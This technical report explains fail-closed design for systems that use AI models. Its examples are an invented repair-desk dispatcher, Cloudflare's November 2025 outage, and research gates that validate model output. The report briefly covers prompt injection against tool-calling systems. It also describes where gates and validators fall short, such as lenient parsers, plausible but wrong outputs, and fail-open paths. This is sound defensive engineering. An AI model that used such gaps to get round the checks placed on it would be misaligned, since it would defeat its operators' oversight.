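# Fail-closed design for AI components: falling back to a deterministic baseline when a model's output cannot be validated

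## AI components whose output has direct consequences

Fail-closed design means building software around an AI model so that ordinary code must check the model's output before it takes effect. If the output fails the check or never arrives, the software uses the result of a simpler procedure that does not involve the model. The idea suits any kind of model, but most recent work concerns large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to produce written replies. Many companies use these models to write text for people to read. Some also use them to make small decisions inside other software, such as which request to block, which tool to run or which repair to do first.

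Whether a model's output needs a fail-closed design depends on what happens to it next. If a model drafts a letter to a customer and a clerk reads the draft before posting it, the clerk can correct a wrong date. If a model returns the text "close switch 14" and a program reads that text and closes the switch, no one checks the output first. The second output lies on a consequential path, which is the chain of steps by which an output causes a real effect without a further independent decision. A clerk who approves two hundred lists a day with one click, and sees nothing but the model's output, adds a step to the path but hardly makes an independent decision.

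Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), treats it as most serious where a system calls tools or other programs based on the model's output, because an attacker who can control the output can also control the tools. The NCSC advises concentrating on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", which give the same result every time for the same input, to limit what the system can do, and not just on keeping malicious text out.

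AI errors can be more serious in essential services. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). This joint guidance is for owners and operators of operational technology, the computers that run physical plant. The agencies list risks including process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses a safety procedure. The guidance ends by stressing human decision-making and failsafe mechanisms, according to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*.

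Engineers accept these risks because the model can improve the result. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses language-model agents to plan how to restore power after an outage on simulated networks. At each step, the agents can reconnect a load, repair a line, close a switch to open another route, or start a local generator. On the largest network, with ten steps allowed, the system restored a priority-weighted load of 3.23, compared with 2.47 for a conventional tree search. With fifteen steps, the results were closer, at 4.63 and 4.47. The agents never operate the grid directly. A deterministic power-flow calculation checks every plan before its first step goes ahead, and the system falls back to a fixed rule when the agents' output is unusable.

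### The four parts

A component of this kind has four parts. The model produces a proposed output. The validator is code, separate from the model, that accepts or rejects that output before anything uses it. The deterministic baseline is a procedure that uses no model, gives the same result for the same input, and can run when the model cannot. The switching rule determines whether the model's result or the baseline's is used.

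The validator should be separate code, not a language model checking its own work. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) discusses an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned how to rearrange blocks. Its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. A program that encoded the rules of the task could tell valid plans from invalid ones, but when GPT-4 itself judged 100 plans, it accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. Newer models are far more capable, so those rates are out of date. The underlying problem remains because models that share training data or context can make similar errors, and a bad output is likely to pass a check that has the same flaws as the model that produced it.

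The baseline must also run without the model's output, because a procedure that needs that output as an input would stop when the model stopped. Samani and Atkeson point to optimisers that use a language model's suggestions but continue searching without the model when the suggestions do not help.

### The repair desk

From here on, this report uses an invented example. A utility's repair desk has six reported faults, F1 to F6, and one crew. Each job takes an hour, including travel. The person who answers the phone gives each fault a severity code, from 1 (danger to people) to 3 (minor), and types in what the caller said.

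| Fault | Reported | Severity code | Free-text report |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 06:10 | 2 | Twelve houses without power |
| F2 | 06:25 | 1 | Live line down across the road to the school |
| F3 | 06:40 | 3 | Kitchen lights flicker now and then |
| F4 | 07:05 | 2 | One house without power; resident on a ventilator, battery good for three hours |
| F5 | 07:20 | 1 | Line down inside a locked, fenced yard |
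| F6 | 07:30 | 3 | Street lamp out |

The baseline ignores the last column and sorts by severity code, then by time of report, which gives F2, F5, F1, F4, F3, F6. In this order, the crew starts at 07:45 and reaches F4 at 10:45, forty minutes after the ventilator's battery runs out. A language model can read the last column, and a good one would propose F2, F4, F5, F1, F3, F6. The crew would still go to the live line first, but would reach the ventilator at 08:45 and leave the fenced yard until later.

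One request passes through the four parts as follows. At 07:45 the desk's software collects the open faults, runs the baseline and stores its order. It then sends the six reports to the model, tells it to return only the fault numbers, most urgent first, and starts a ten-second timer. The validator checks that the model's text answer arrived in time, is a plain list, and contains each of the six numbers exactly once. The switching rule forwards the model's order if every check passes and the stored order otherwise. Either way, the dispatch program receives a list of six faults and sends the first address to the crew.

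No dispatcher reviews the list, so the whole sequence from the model's answer to the crew's departure is a consequential path.

### How the model can fail

Five things can go wrong with the model's answer.

- No answer arrives. On 13 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude models had a disruption that also affected the interface other companies' programs use to call them, according to McNeal (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude is experiencing a widespread outage, causing elevated errors*. On its status page, Anthropic (2026) gave that interface's uptime as 99.17% over the 90 days to 10 June, which leaves the equivalent of about 18 hours of downtime. The service can also be up and still return nothing, for instance when a model uses its whole allowance of text on intermediate reasoning.

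- The answer arrives late. In a test of automated equipment diagnosis, *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) found that one model took 4.5 seconds to respond and another 14.4. The slower model tied its diagnoses more closely to the evidence. A ten-second limit at the repair desk would therefore have thrown away the better of the two.

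- The answer is malformed. The model may wrap the list in a friendly sentence, or stop halfway through. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, described a required format to nine models in the prompt and checked 3,997 attempts. Between 3.5% and 66.1% of attempts failed, depending on the model. The commonest fault was formatting marks around the data, yet stripping the marks rescued only 48% of those cases, because the rest broke another rule underneath. Retries helped a great deal: with up to three more tries at each stage, 948 of 973 runs finished. Verma did not test the vendors' own modes for forcing a format, which prevent many errors of this kind.

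- The answer contains an unknown fault number. The list reads F2, F4, F9, F1, F3, F6, and there is no F9. Omissions and repeats belong here too. A program for choosing biological experiments, which *CADS* (2026) describes, deletes invalid and duplicate identifiers from a model's list and fills the gaps by seeded random choice from the eligible ones.

- The order is plausible but wrong. Suppose the model returns F1, F4, F2, F5, F3, F6. Every fault is there once, and putting twelve dark houses and a ventilator first looks reasonable. It also leaves a live line across the road to a school until 09:45.

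The last failure, output that is valid but incorrect, differs in kind from the other four, and researchers who measure model errors classify it separately. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) counts a valid but incorrect prediction as a mistake, and a response that is cut off or lacks the required answer as invalid. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) notes that a validator checking a model's choice of dictionary form for a word can accept an entry that is wrong in context.

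The closest measurement of how often a desk should expect failures comes from a similar task. *Stochasticity Is Not the Hard Part* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 800 requests, split between two models, to order the topics of a computing course so that prerequisites came first. The models returned 792 valid orders. Of the eight failures, four were empty responses, three put a topic before one it depended on, and one was caused by a dropped connection. All 400 requests to one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded. At the overall failure rate of 1%, a desk that rebuilt its list every fifteen minutes would see about one failure a day. The three misordered lists contained every topic, so a validator that checked only for missing or unknown items would have accepted them.

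### Three responses

The desk's programmers have to choose what the software does when an answer is missing or unusable. If they do not, the programming language's default behavior applies, and often the program crashes when it tries to read a list that is not there. The crew then has no list until somebody notices, although the severity codes and times are in the database.

The program's second option is to trust the output and carry on with whatever fault numbers it can find. If the list includes F9, the program may send the crew to an address from an old, closed job. If the list broke off after F4, the program drops four faults from the morning's work without any error message. If the model returned nothing, the program has no fault numbers to use.

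The third response is to use the baseline. The crew leaves for the live line at 07:45, as it would have before the utility bought the model. The drawback is that F4 waits until 10:45, so someone should know that the desk is running without the model's output from the reports.

Chowdhury and Li built the third response into their restoration system. Their code falls back if a call to the model fails or returns no text, or if the output is in the wrong format, picks a plan that does not exist or includes an action outside the permitted set. When the agent that chooses between plans gives no usable answer, the code takes the plan with the highest score on a fixed formula. The formula adds weighted terms for the load restored and the number of critical loads reconnected, and subtracts weighted penalties for voltage and line-loading violations. In the tests on the largest network, all the agents'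 outputs were well formed and this fallback never ran. That is encouraging about the models, but those runs provide no evidence of how good the fallback is.

None of the three responses deals with the plausible but wrong order. The validator accepts it, the switching rule forwards it, and the crew drives to F1.

### Two roots

The idea comes from security engineering and fault-tolerant software. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults," which it credits to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Saltzer and Schroeder argued that if a system grants access only on explicit permission, a mistake tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person soon complains. If the system grants access except where a rule forbids it, a mistake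 tends to admit someone who should stay out, and nobody may notice. The repair desk's validator follows the first pattern, since it accepts only lists made of the six known faults rather than trying to list bad answers. Refusing access is enough to protect a file, but a repair crew still needs to be sent somewhere when the validator rejects an answer. Fault-tolerant software added a fallback, in which a simpler alternate runs when the primary routine's result fails a check. Examples include the recovery blocks of the 1970s and, later, the Simplex architecture for control systems.

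## What failing closed means and how it differs from the alternatives

The repair desk fails closed when its software rejects a bad list and sends the crew out in the baseline order. Engineers have names for several other ways a system can respond when part of it breaks.

| Term | What happens on an error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | The system withholds the failed part's authority and takes a predetermined restrictive or baseline outcome | The repair desk gets a list containing F9, discards it and uses the baseline order |
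| Fail open | The request or action goes ahead without the failed check | A spam filter crashes and the mail server delivers every message unfiltered |
| Fail stale | The system keeps using the last configuration or result known to be good | A navigation app loses its connection and plans routes from a ten-minute-old traffic map |
| Fail safe | The system moves to the state least likely to hurt anyone | A train's brake hose splits, and the loss of air pressure applies the brakes |
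| Fail fast | The program stops at once and reports the error | A program finds a setting missing at start-up and quits with a message naming it |
| Fail operational | The system carries on with its task despite the fault | An airliner's automatic landing system loses one computer near the ground and the others complete the landing |

Several of these terms can apply to one system because they describe different things. Open, closed and stale describe what the system does with the request or result. Fail safe concerns injury, fail fast concerns how soon the program stops, and fail operational concerns whether the service continues. The repair desk fails closed with respect to the model but continues dispatching. An aircraft engineer would probably call that degraded operation, since the crew reaches the ventilator two hours later than it would with the model's order.

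Failing fast inside one component can also help the surrounding system fail closed. If the code that calls the model stops with an error as soon as something goes wrong, the switching rule can use the baseline without waiting for the ten-second timer. This works only if other code catches the error.

### Where security and safety engineers disagree

The word "safe" causes the most confusion. In Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults," the safe outcome is to refuse access. *CWE-636*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses kept by the US non-profit MITRE, uses the word in the same way. According to the entry, many insecure designs come from a wish to "fail functional" and keep support costs down, when the product should be "failing safe."

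Locksmiths use "fail-safe" to mean the opposite of failing closed. A fail-safe electric lock opens when the power fails, so that people can leave a burning building. A lock that stays shut is called fail-secure. A security engineer who orders a fail-safe lock for a server room, expecting it to stay shut, may get a door that anyone can open by cutting the power.

The terms "open" and "closed" can mislead because their meaning depends on the field. A fail-closed valve stops the flow, which suits a fuel line but could be disastrous in a cooling system. A closed electrical switch lets current through. At a power company, "the switch fails closed" could therefore mean that the line stays live, while the software team uses the same words to mean that the system refuses a command. A specification is clearer if it names the error and describes what happens to the request, the equipment and the people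 waiting.

### Advisers and gates

Among software engineers, "fails closed" can mean that work continues or that it stops, depending on the model's role. The model may be an adviser, which improves a result the system could produce without it, or a gate, which decides whether something else may proceed.

The repair desk's model is an adviser, so failing closed removes its influence and leaves the crew with an order to follow.

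Suppose the utility adds a second model as a gate, which reads a crew's notes after a repair and decides whether the control room may switch the line back on. If the model returns nothing and the software fails closed, the predetermined outcome is a refusal, so the line stays off and the twelve houses at F1 have no power until a person makes the decision. Only the dispatch list remains in service when its model fails, so a manager who hears that both components fail closed could wrongly expect the same of the line.

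The same model can also serve both roles for different users. If one program uses a risk score to sort a queue and another uses it to reject applications, a missing score delays some cases in the first program and stops every application in the second.

### A gate that blocks on every error

Developers who use AI coding agents sometimes paste passwords, customer records or unreleased plans into their prompts. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a gate that tries to catch this material before it reaches the agent. A separate language model reads each prompt alongside a 106-line policy written in ordinary language and returns a verdict of allow, block or review.

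The software around that model blocks the prompt in four situations:

- The model does not answer within a time limit, ten seconds by default.
- The software cannot parse the answer.
- The call to the model fails, for example because of a network or authentication error.
- The answer contains a verdict that the software does not recognise.

Park and colleagues justify the rule on the grounds that letting a secret through the gate exposes it irreversibly, whereas blocking a harmless prompt only inconveniences a developer.

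This argument is convincing for a single prompt but weaker for an outage, when the gate blocks every prompt from every developer. At the uptime Anthropic published for its API, a gate with no second provider would block every prompt for about 18 hours in 90 days. The ten-second limit should rarely cause problems, since 95% of replies in the tests arrived within 2.4 seconds.

The tests used 927 artificial prompts, 368 of which contained something sensitive. The gate stopped 355 of those and let 13 through. It also blocked 17 of the 559 harmless prompts (3.0%). Failing closed did not prevent the 13 misses, because in each case the gate had a usable verdict that was wrong.

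The tests also show that how often the gate blocks prompts depends heavily on what counts as an error. About 10% of the model's replies were not valid JSON, the data format that the software expected. Under the written rule, each of those replies should have blocked its prompt, but the tests used a more lenient parser that extracted the verdicts instead. If the strict rule had applied, and the malformed replies had been spread evenly across harmless and sensitive prompts, the gate would have blocked roughly 13% of the harmless ones. Blocking that many might lead developers to look for a way around the gate.

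Two other models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Ministral 8B, returned valid JSON every time, so the strict rule would not have rejected any of their replies. But they were worse at the main task, stopping 86.4% and 89.7% of sensitive prompts respectively, against 96.5% for the model with the formatting problem. A lenient parser may be the better compromise, but it then becomes part of the gate, and its programmers have to make sure that it never extracts "allow" from a reply unless that verdict is clear.

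### Actions that stay available

Refusing a command to a moving machine can leave it in a dangerous position, whereas blocking a prompt leaves nothing half done. A robot whose stop commands need a gate's approval is worse than one with no gate.

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a gate for robots that take plans from a language model. The gate is ordinary code that compares every action the model proposes with a mission that an authorised person has digitally signed. For ordinary actions, the gate fails closed. It rejects the action if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a required field is missing, the information about the robot's state is out of date, or the checking program has an error. The gate gives a reason code and may request clarification or a newly signed mission.

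Chepuri and Srivastava acknowledge that this rule can halt useful work when the gate, the clock or the network is down. They therefore treat emergency safety separately from progress on the mission. A few emergency actions can be authorised in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate policy sets narrow conditions for when the robot may use each one.

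Choosing the fallback actions takes some thought because stopping can be harmful. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit blocks it, which is a good reason to include returning to a safe position among the actions.

If the gate crashes, the robot's controller must not start executing the model's commands directly. Engineers have to make sure the model's commands can reach the motors only through the gate, because otherwise a crash would make the design fail open.

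### The outage of 18 November 2025

The designers of the systems described so far chose what would happen on an error. The largest recent failure involving a model in this position, which Cloudflare (2025) described in detail the day it happened, is harder to classify.

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, passing on requests and filtering out attacks. Its Bot Management product includes a machine-learning model that scores every request to indicate whether a person or an automated program sent it. Website owners can write rules that block requests based on the score. The model relies on a "feature file" that lists the traits of a request that it uses as inputs. Cloudflare's software rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network so the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

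At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the access permissions on a database. The query that built the feature file did not specify which part of the database to read, and after the change it began returning duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features. Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, had reserved memory for at most 200, and the new file exceeded that limit.

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. In the new proxy, the code that loaded the file could not handle an error at that point, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis November 18 2025* includes a request made from outside the network during the outage. The response was a server error without the components that Cloudflare normally adds to challenge suspected bots.

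The old proxy kept running but wrongly gave every request a score of zero. Rules meant to block bots then blocked large numbers of real people. Sites whose rules did not use the score were not affected.

Nobody had chosen how either proxy would fail. The new one seemed from outside to fail closed, because it refused requests. The oversized file had exceeded a limit of 200, which existed to manage memory, and the code did not handle the resulting error, so the programming language's default behavior was to crash. The old proxy seemed to fail open, because it passed requests on. It used zero in place of a missing score, and customers' rules treated the zero as a real score, so they treated unscored visitors as bots. If the old proxy had marked the score as missing, each site's owner could have chosen what to do about it.

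Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan from the following month, identifies two points at which better defaults would probably have spared customers. The code that read the file should have fallen back on validated defaults, even though this would have lost some recent fine-tuning in bot detection. If the bot module still failed, the proxy should have let traffic through with "a passable classification." Both remedies treat the model as advisory, since the network could have carried the traffic without it.

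Other Cloudflare products depended on the same proxy, and their failures show the difference between components that inform a decision and components that control access. Email Security lost a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses but kept delivering mail, with less accurate spam detection. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, rejected most login attempts, and none of the rejected attempts let anyone through to an application. People already logged in could continue. The rejections frustrated users, but admitting everyone when the login system broke would have been worse.

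A gate can also lock out the people who could repair the damage. The login page for Cloudflare's customer dashboard relied on Turnstile, a tool that checks whether a visitor is human, which was down. Customers who were not already logged in could not reach their settings, where they might have switched off the rules blocking their visitors. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its staff from the tools they needed.

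At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute update might contain a good file or a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack, so the engineers took a while to find the cause. At 14:24 they stopped the updates, and they then sent out an earlier version of the file. In effect, they made the system fail stale by hand, about three hours after the first errors. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, but the last services did not recover until 17:06.

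### Cloudflare's order of preference

By May 2026, Cloudflare had made failing stale the default, so its services now keep the last known good configuration where possible. For the remaining cases, engineers have reviewed each one and chosen to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. If the bot model received another unreadable file, the software would reject it and keep using the old one. If there were no old file, the software would fail open and let the traffic through.

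Failing stale comes first because it keeps the traffic flowing and preserves most of the protection. A bot model with a slightly old list of features should work almost as well as one with the latest list. However, the software has to detect a bad file before discarding the good one, so failing stale depends on a validator as much as failing closed does.

It also depends on how quickly the stored material goes out of date. A configuration file may stay useful for days, but a model's answer about particular cases can be out of date within an hour. If the repair desk reused its 07:45 list at 09:45, the list would still include F2 and F4, which the crew had already fixed, and would omit any fault reported since. The desk would do better to run the baseline again on the current faults.

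Cloudflare had a second outage on 5 December 2025, when its network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. While trying to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability, engineers changed a security tool, and the change led the code to try to use an object that did not exist. Cloudflare concluded that both outages came from code that assumed its inputs would always be valid.

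The company now allows the crash-on-error instruction that stopped the new proxy only in tests and build scripts. AI reviewers check code changes against this and other rules, and flag possible violations for a person to examine. Most configuration changes now reach the network gradually, and the system automatically reverses them if something goes wrong. A bad file should therefore affect only a small share of traffic before the system withdraws it.

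### Failing open as a listed weakness

Cloudflare's decision to let traffic through when bot detection fails goes against standard security advice. MITRE's entry, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')," covers any product designed to respond to an error by falling back to the weakest encryption, the most permissive access rules, or any other state that is less secure than the available alternatives.

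One of MITRE's examples is a network switch, which normally sends data only to the machine that should receive it. An attacker can fill the switch's address table with false entries. Some switches then broadcast data to every connected machine, including the attacker's.

Engineers still build software that fails open, including AI software. GCVE's *CWE-636 Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 129 vulnerabilities of this type in late August 2026, including at least one withdrawn duplicate. The duplicate was for a flaw in the AI agent OpenClaw, whose connection to the chat service Mattermost could fail open when the channel type was missing.

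The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a widely used list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. The 2025 edition, which OWASP lists as current, has a new category for mishandling exceptional conditions, as Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* explains. The advice for developers summarised in eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* includes designing systems to "fail closed" so that security controls still apply when something goes wrong.

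MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* links that category to 24 weaknesses, including failing open (CWE-636) and the uncaught exception, an error that no part of the program handles. The crash in Cloudflare's new proxy closely resembles an uncaught exception. A team that removed every fail-open path but left uncaught exceptions in place would still have a weakness on the list.

Under MITRE's definition, Cloudflare's last resort for bot detection counts as failing open, since refusing all unscored traffic would be more secure. But refusing every visitor would also take customers' websites offline, which is what many attackers are trying to do. The proxy also applies firewall rules and defences against floods of traffic, which can continue without the bot score. A login check is different, because admitting the wrong person may defeat an application's main protection.

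It also matters whether an attacker can cause the failure. In MITRE's example, the attacker makes the switch fail and then benefits from the result. If outsiders could crash Cloudflare's bot model at will, failing open would let them turn off bot detection before an attack. The 18 November failure was caused by an internal database change that no outsider controlled, although anyone running bots at the time could have exploited a gap in detection.

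Even then, one default will not suit every website. A newspaper would probably accept some unwanted bots for an hour to keep its pages online. A ticket seller might rather turn everyone away for ten minutes than let bots buy every seat.

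## Validation that drops outputs the system does not recognise

A system can fail closed only on the errors its validator detects. The repair desk's validator checks outputs against a closed list, the complete set of identifiers or actions the system recognises. At 07:45 that list consists of the six open faults. Anything else the model returns, such as F9, is unknown, and the validator does not need to interpret it.

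When the validator finds an error, the software can change the bad item, discard it, or discard the whole output. The right choice depends on how the parts of the output relate to each other.

### Four checks in order

| Check | What it asks | Repair-desk answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Can the program read the output as a plain list? | "Happy to help! I'd start with F2..." |
| Closed list | Does the system recognise every item? | F2, F4, F9, F1, F3, F6 |
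| Relations | Do the items fit together? | F2, F4, F4, F1, F3, F6, which repeats F4 and omits F5 |
| State and permission | May the system do this now? | A list that includes F3, which the caller cancelled while the model was working |

The order matters because each check relies on the ones before it. A program cannot look up a fault number until it has extracted one from the text, and there is no point checking whether F9 is still open if F9 never existed. The state check comes last because the state can change during the ten seconds the desk allows for an answer. It should use the live database, not the copy of the reports that went to the model.

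The relations between fields matter more when an output has several of them. *Route Before Response* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteBR, a controller that sends customers' requests to the right service at a financial institution. RouteBR recognises "account analysis" as a service, along with various topics that a customer might ask about. Account analysis works only on an account or an investment fund, so a request to run it on a topic fails, even though both names are on the closed list.

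Running the checks in a fixed order also helps engineers find the cause of a failure. RouteBR records the first check that failed and the value that failed it, which distinguishes failures that would otherwise look like the same refusal. A malformed reply goes to the people who maintain the connection to the model, an unknown service to those who maintain the catalogue, and an unknown fund to those who maintain the register of funds.

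Stopping at the first failure can hide others. If the desk's log reports only F9, the programmers may fix that problem and then discover that the model also repeats F4. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in its framework for testing the advice that language models give to industrial plant operators. Each proposed action has to pass five gates, which cover the completeness of the record, the evidence, the hazard, the system's authority to act, and the physical consequences. The report names the first gate that failed and also lists every failed check. A proposal that fails any gate receives no score, so a correct diagnosis cannot make up for an action the system has no authority to take.

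The log should also separate bad answers from missing ones. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes an automated system for auditing waybills, the documents that travel with freight. In one early test, 13.5% of cases went to a language model, and every call failed with a network error. The software approved those cases by default, and the test script did not log calls to the model. As a result, the new version at first seemed to perform about as well as the existing one. The researchers found the real difference only after repairing the connection.

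### Dropping an item and completing the list

The desk's validator, as described so far, rejects the whole list if a single entry is wrong. That wastes information when the other entries are good. A more forgiving method drops the bad entries and fills the gaps from the baseline:

1. Start with an empty list.
2. Go through the model's answer from left to right. Add each item that is an open fault and is not already on the list. Skip everything else and log it.
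3. Go through the baseline order from left to right. Add each fault that is not already on the list.

Suppose the model returns [F4, F9, F2, F4]. Step 2 keeps F4 and F2 and drops the unknown F9 and the second F4. The baseline order is F2, F5, F1, F4, F3, F6, so step 3 skips F2 and F4, which are already in the list, and adds F5, F1, F3 and F6. The crew receives [F4, F2, F5, F1, F3, F6].

The result always contains each of the six faults exactly once, whatever the model returns. The proof has three parts:

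- The method never invents a fault. Step 2 adds only open faults, and step 3 adds only items from the baseline order, which contains nothing but open faults.
- It never repeats a fault, because both steps check that an item is absent before adding it.
- It never loses a fault. Every open fault appears somewhere in the baseline order, so step 3 reaches it and either finds it on the list or adds it. Neither step removes anything.

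The dispatch program needs a list that contains each of the six faults exactly once. The result is the baseline order if the model returns nothing, and the model's own order, unchanged, if it returns a complete and correct list.

The proof assumes that the closed list and the baseline order come from the same snapshot of the database. If a seventh fault arrives after the baseline has run but before the software builds the closed list, the baseline order will not include it, and the desk will lose it if the model also omits it. The software should use one snapshot for both and leave the new fault for the next run.

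Researchers encountered the same errors when they first used language models to sort search results. *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced the method of numbering the passages and asking the model to list the numbers in order of relevance. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) lists four ways such rankings went wrong: the model left documents out, refused the task, repeated a document, or ranked the same documents differently when their input order changed. Drop-and-complete handles the first three, returning the baseline order after a refusal. It cannot detect the fourth, because each of the conflicting orders is a valid permutation.

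The proof also does not show that the repaired order is a good one. In the example, the crew reaches the ventilator at 07:45, well before its battery runs out, but leaves a live line across the road to the school until 08:45. The baseline would have dealt with the live line first and reached the ventilator forty minutes too late. It is hard to say which order is better. There is also some reason to doubt the two entries kept from the model's output, since the other two were wrong.

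The method can also give too much weight to a very poor answer. If the model returns only F6, the crew will start the day by fixing a street lamp. The desk could guard against this by using the baseline unless at least five of the six entries are valid. That rule would also discard [F4, F9, F2, F4], so the ventilator would have to wait.

This validation works only if the syntax check stays strict. Suppose the model writes "I would not send anyone to F6 before F2." A program that searches the text for fault numbers will find F6 and then F2, the reverse of the order the model meant. Researchers who accept loosely formatted answers run a similar risk. The parser in *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) takes the first whole number between 1 and 100 as the model's score, so it would read "I used 3 criteria and give this 85" as a score of 3. The parser in *Double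 counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) takes the first probability in the right format. One answer contained several, and the first and last differed by 0.23.

### Clamping a value

A fault number is either on the list or not, but a quantity can be slightly too large, in which case the validator can clamp it (replace it with the nearest permitted value).

*Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (Chauhan and Pendyala, 2026) tested clamps together with caps on the number of actions. HAProxy is a load balancer, a program that shares incoming requests among servers. In the tests, about a third of the servers returned an error for 5% of their requests. Every ten seconds, a language model read the error rates and could change a server's share of the traffic, take a server out of use, put one back, or do nothing.

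Ordinary code then limited the model's proposals to three actions per step, at most one of which could take a server out of use. The model could set a server's traffic weight between 1 and 100, but could change it by no more than 50. The code dropped surplus actions, clamped excessive changes and logged every intervention.

Across 224 ten-minute runs with 15 open models, at least one limit applied on 1.63% of steps. Of those steps, 120 involved clamps, 62 involved attempts to remove several servers at once, and 12 involved too many actions. The rate rose from 0.56% with three servers to 2.38% with nine, when there were more faulty servers to remove.

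A model that rarely hits a limit is not necessarily competent. Neither Gemma 4 E4B nor Granite 4.0 350M ever hit one. Gemma correctly identified the faulty servers in every run, but Granite never took a server out of use, so it was no help.

Chauhan and Pendyala conclude that the limits make unreliable models safe enough to deploy. The evidence is weaker than it could be because every run had the limits switched on. In the worst configuration, which used three servers, customers received nearly eight times as many errors as they would have without a model. The cap on removing servers never applied in the three-server runs. A model that removes one server every ten seconds stays within the cap but could take all three out of use in under half a minute. A limit on the total number out of use would prevent that, but the validator would have to check the current state of the servers as well as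 the latest proposal.

Clamping suits this task because a smaller change in the same direction is usually still sensible, and the model produces another output ten seconds later. It is riskier when an out-of-range value could mean something else. If a program asks for a probability between 0 and 1 and the model returns 85, that probably means 85%, but clamping would change it to 1, which means certainty. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* takes the more cautious approach of replacing such answers with the prior, the probability before the new evidence, and flagging the replacement.

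A validator should never clamp an identifier to the nearest valid one. The open fault numbered closest to F9 is F6, the street lamp, but that closeness is no evidence that F9 was a mistake for F6.

### Rejecting the whole output

Dropping and clamping both assume that the rest of the output still makes sense after the change. Sometimes it does not. Suppose the utility asks a model to plan the repair of the live line at F2, and the correct plan has two steps:

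1. Open switch 14 to cut the power to the line.
2. Repair the line.

Suppose a model produces a plan that first cuts the power to a line at switch 41 and then sends a crew to handle the line, but there is no switch 41. If the validator drops the first step and keeps the second, the crew will be sent to handle a live line. Replacing 41 with the nearest real switch could cut the power somewhere else and leave the crew in the same danger. The validator has to reject the whole plan and either use a standard procedure or make the crew wait.

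Programmers can test for this by taking a correct output, deleting each part in turn, and asking whether what remains would be acceptable. The repair order passes because completing the list puts the missing fault back, but the switching plan fails.

*REASONING COMPILER* (Tang, Priebe and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that passes this test. A language model suggests changes to make a program run faster, and code checks each suggestion against a known set of permitted changes. Every permitted change leaves the program's results the same, so the code can discard an invalid suggestion and apply the others. The program may run more slowly than it could have, but it will still give the right answers. The system falls back to a model-free search method only when all the suggestions at a step are invalid.

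The load balancer is a less clear case. If a model proposes putting one server back into service and taking another out, and the validator drops only the first action, the system ends up with less capacity than the full proposal would have given it.

Software that rejects an output needs a substitute. In the power-restoration system described earlier, Chowdhury and Li prepare the substitute from the same closed list that limits the model. Before calling any model, the code lists the actions currently possible on the network. It includes a load only if power can reach it, a line only if it has failed, a switch only if it is open, and a generator only if it is not running. Looking up an action on this list therefore checks both its name and whether the state of the network allows it.

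The model must build its plans from a shortlist of actions drawn from that list. If its plans are unusable, the code builds others from the same shortlist. If the model fails to choose between sound plans, the code chooses using the scoring formula described earlier. For example, if every weight in the formula were 1, a plan that restored 1.2 units of priority-weighted load and one critical load without breaking any limits would score 2.2. A plan that restored 1.6 units and one critical load but caused one voltage violation would score 1.6, so the code would choose the first. Operators can change the weights, for example to give hospitals more importance in an emergency.

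The code then runs a final check on the chosen action. If the action would push the voltage more than 5% from its normal level or overload a line, the code cancels it and returns the simulated network to its previous state.

### Constraining generation in advance

Software can also prevent the model from producing an unknown item. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, choosing each from a large vocabulary, and a program with access to the model's internals can limit that choice. *Leveraging Passage Embeddings for Efficient Listwise Reranking with Large Language Models* (2024) does this for search results by replacing the usual vocabulary with the passages the model has yet to rank.

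At the repair desk, the model would choose from six faults, then five, and so on until none remained. It could produce any of 720 lists, and every one would be a valid permutation. The desk would still need the baseline when the service was down or the answer stopped halfway.

Companies that use a model through another firm's interface usually cannot control its vocabulary this closely. A vendor's formatting feature might restrict each entry to one of the six fault numbers, but that alone would not stop the model from listing F4 twice.

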